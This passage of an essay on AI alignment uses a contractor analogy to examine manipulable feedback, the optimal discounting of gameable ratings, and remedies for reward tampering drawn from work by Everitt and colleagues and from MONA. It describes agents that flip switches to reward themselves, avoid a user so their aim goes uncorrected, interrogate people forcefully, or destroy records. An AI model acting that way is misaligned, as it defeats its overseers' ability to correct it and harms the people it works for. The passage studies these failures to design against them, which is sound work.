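The contractor could instead allow for the chance that someone has staged the silence, as he might allow for an unread inbox. Continuing after a staged silence loses $5,000 on average. If the chance of staging is m, treating silence as approval is worth $5,875 × (1 − m) − $5,000 × m, which is positive as long as m is below about 54%, so he should still treat silence as approval even if he thinks someone has staged it half the time.

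But m may not stay fixed. The more the contractor relies on silence, the more the IT manager gains by staging it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this kind of problem. Suppose an online shop wants to score sellers by quality, but can see only their ratings, which they can inflate with fake reviews. If the shop raises a seller's score by β for each extra point of rating, sellers game their ratings in proportion to β:

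rating = quality + β × gaming ability.

Let quality and gaming ability be independent, each with a variance of 1. Once the shop has corrected for the average amount of gaming, the average squared error in its scores is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The error is 1 whether the shop takes ratings at face value (β = 1) or ignores them (β = 0). If it kept adjusting β to fit the latest data until the two agreed, β would be about 0.68 and the error about 0.32. But the error is lowest, at about 0.29, when β is 0.59. Giving ratings less weight than the data seem to justify makes sellers game them less, so the ratings become more informative.

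This works only if the shop can commit to it. When β is 0.59, the weight that best fits the data the shop collects will be 0.74. If sellers expect the shop to raise the weight to 0.74, they will go back to gaming their ratings more. Like the traveller in the desert, the shop does better by following a policy that it will later have reason to abandon.

Discounting isn't always right. If every seller gamed equally well, the shop could subtract the same amount from each rating and lose no information. The result also depends on the shop caring only about quality, and it can reverse if the shop places a high enough value on the skill used in gaming.

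### Using only what the agent can't affect

The other approach is to rely only on evidence that the agent can't shape. The contractor could go by what the client wrote before work began, or have a system he doesn't control send out the reports. This deals with his own manipulation, but not with the IT manager's. The rule would let the contractor use the staged silence as evidence because he has no influence over it, so he still has to ask how the silence came about.

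The counterfactual remedy can also lead an agent to ignore a genuine objection. Suppose the contractor shows the client a working version, and the client realises he hates it. If the default policy was to send only written reports, the client would never have found this out. The contractor would then carry on, because he aims for what the client would have wanted without the demonstration. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent using this method may ignore a correction that people would not have made under the default policy.

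They compare it with direct learning from people's behaviour, as in CIRL. The contractor would then treat the client's reaction to the demonstration as evidence and could change course. But a direct learner needs the probability that people with different wishes would give each answer, including when someone has tampered with the answers. It can't learn these probabilities just by watching, because it never sees what people want. The designer has to supply them, and if they are wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

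Both methods also leave the agent with an incentive to seek more information. This is usually good, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate people about their preferences.

A simpler rule is to pursue the current aim and plan as though it will never change. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its programmed aim wrongly rewards rocks, but its user will correct this if the agent walks past them. The agent can also change its aim by stepping on two switches. An agent designed to get the highest reward, whatever the reward is for, sets both switches in its own favour and collects everything. One designed to protect its current aim avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though its aim will never change has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so it passes the user in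 the course of its work, has its aim corrected, and then gathers diamonds.

*MONA* (2025) has a similar purpose. In this training method, an agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary learning agent can have an incentive to control them all.

But an agent that never expects its aim to change doesn't prepare for a change. A contractor like this might wipe the client's old stock records to make room for the new program, and the client would have nothing to go back to if he cancelled. An uninfluenceable learner can plan for several aims at once, which may make it more careful about such side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent would learn from facts it can't influence, but would plan as though its learning rule will never change. It would then have no reason to stop people from replacing the rule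 if the rule led it to ignore real objections.
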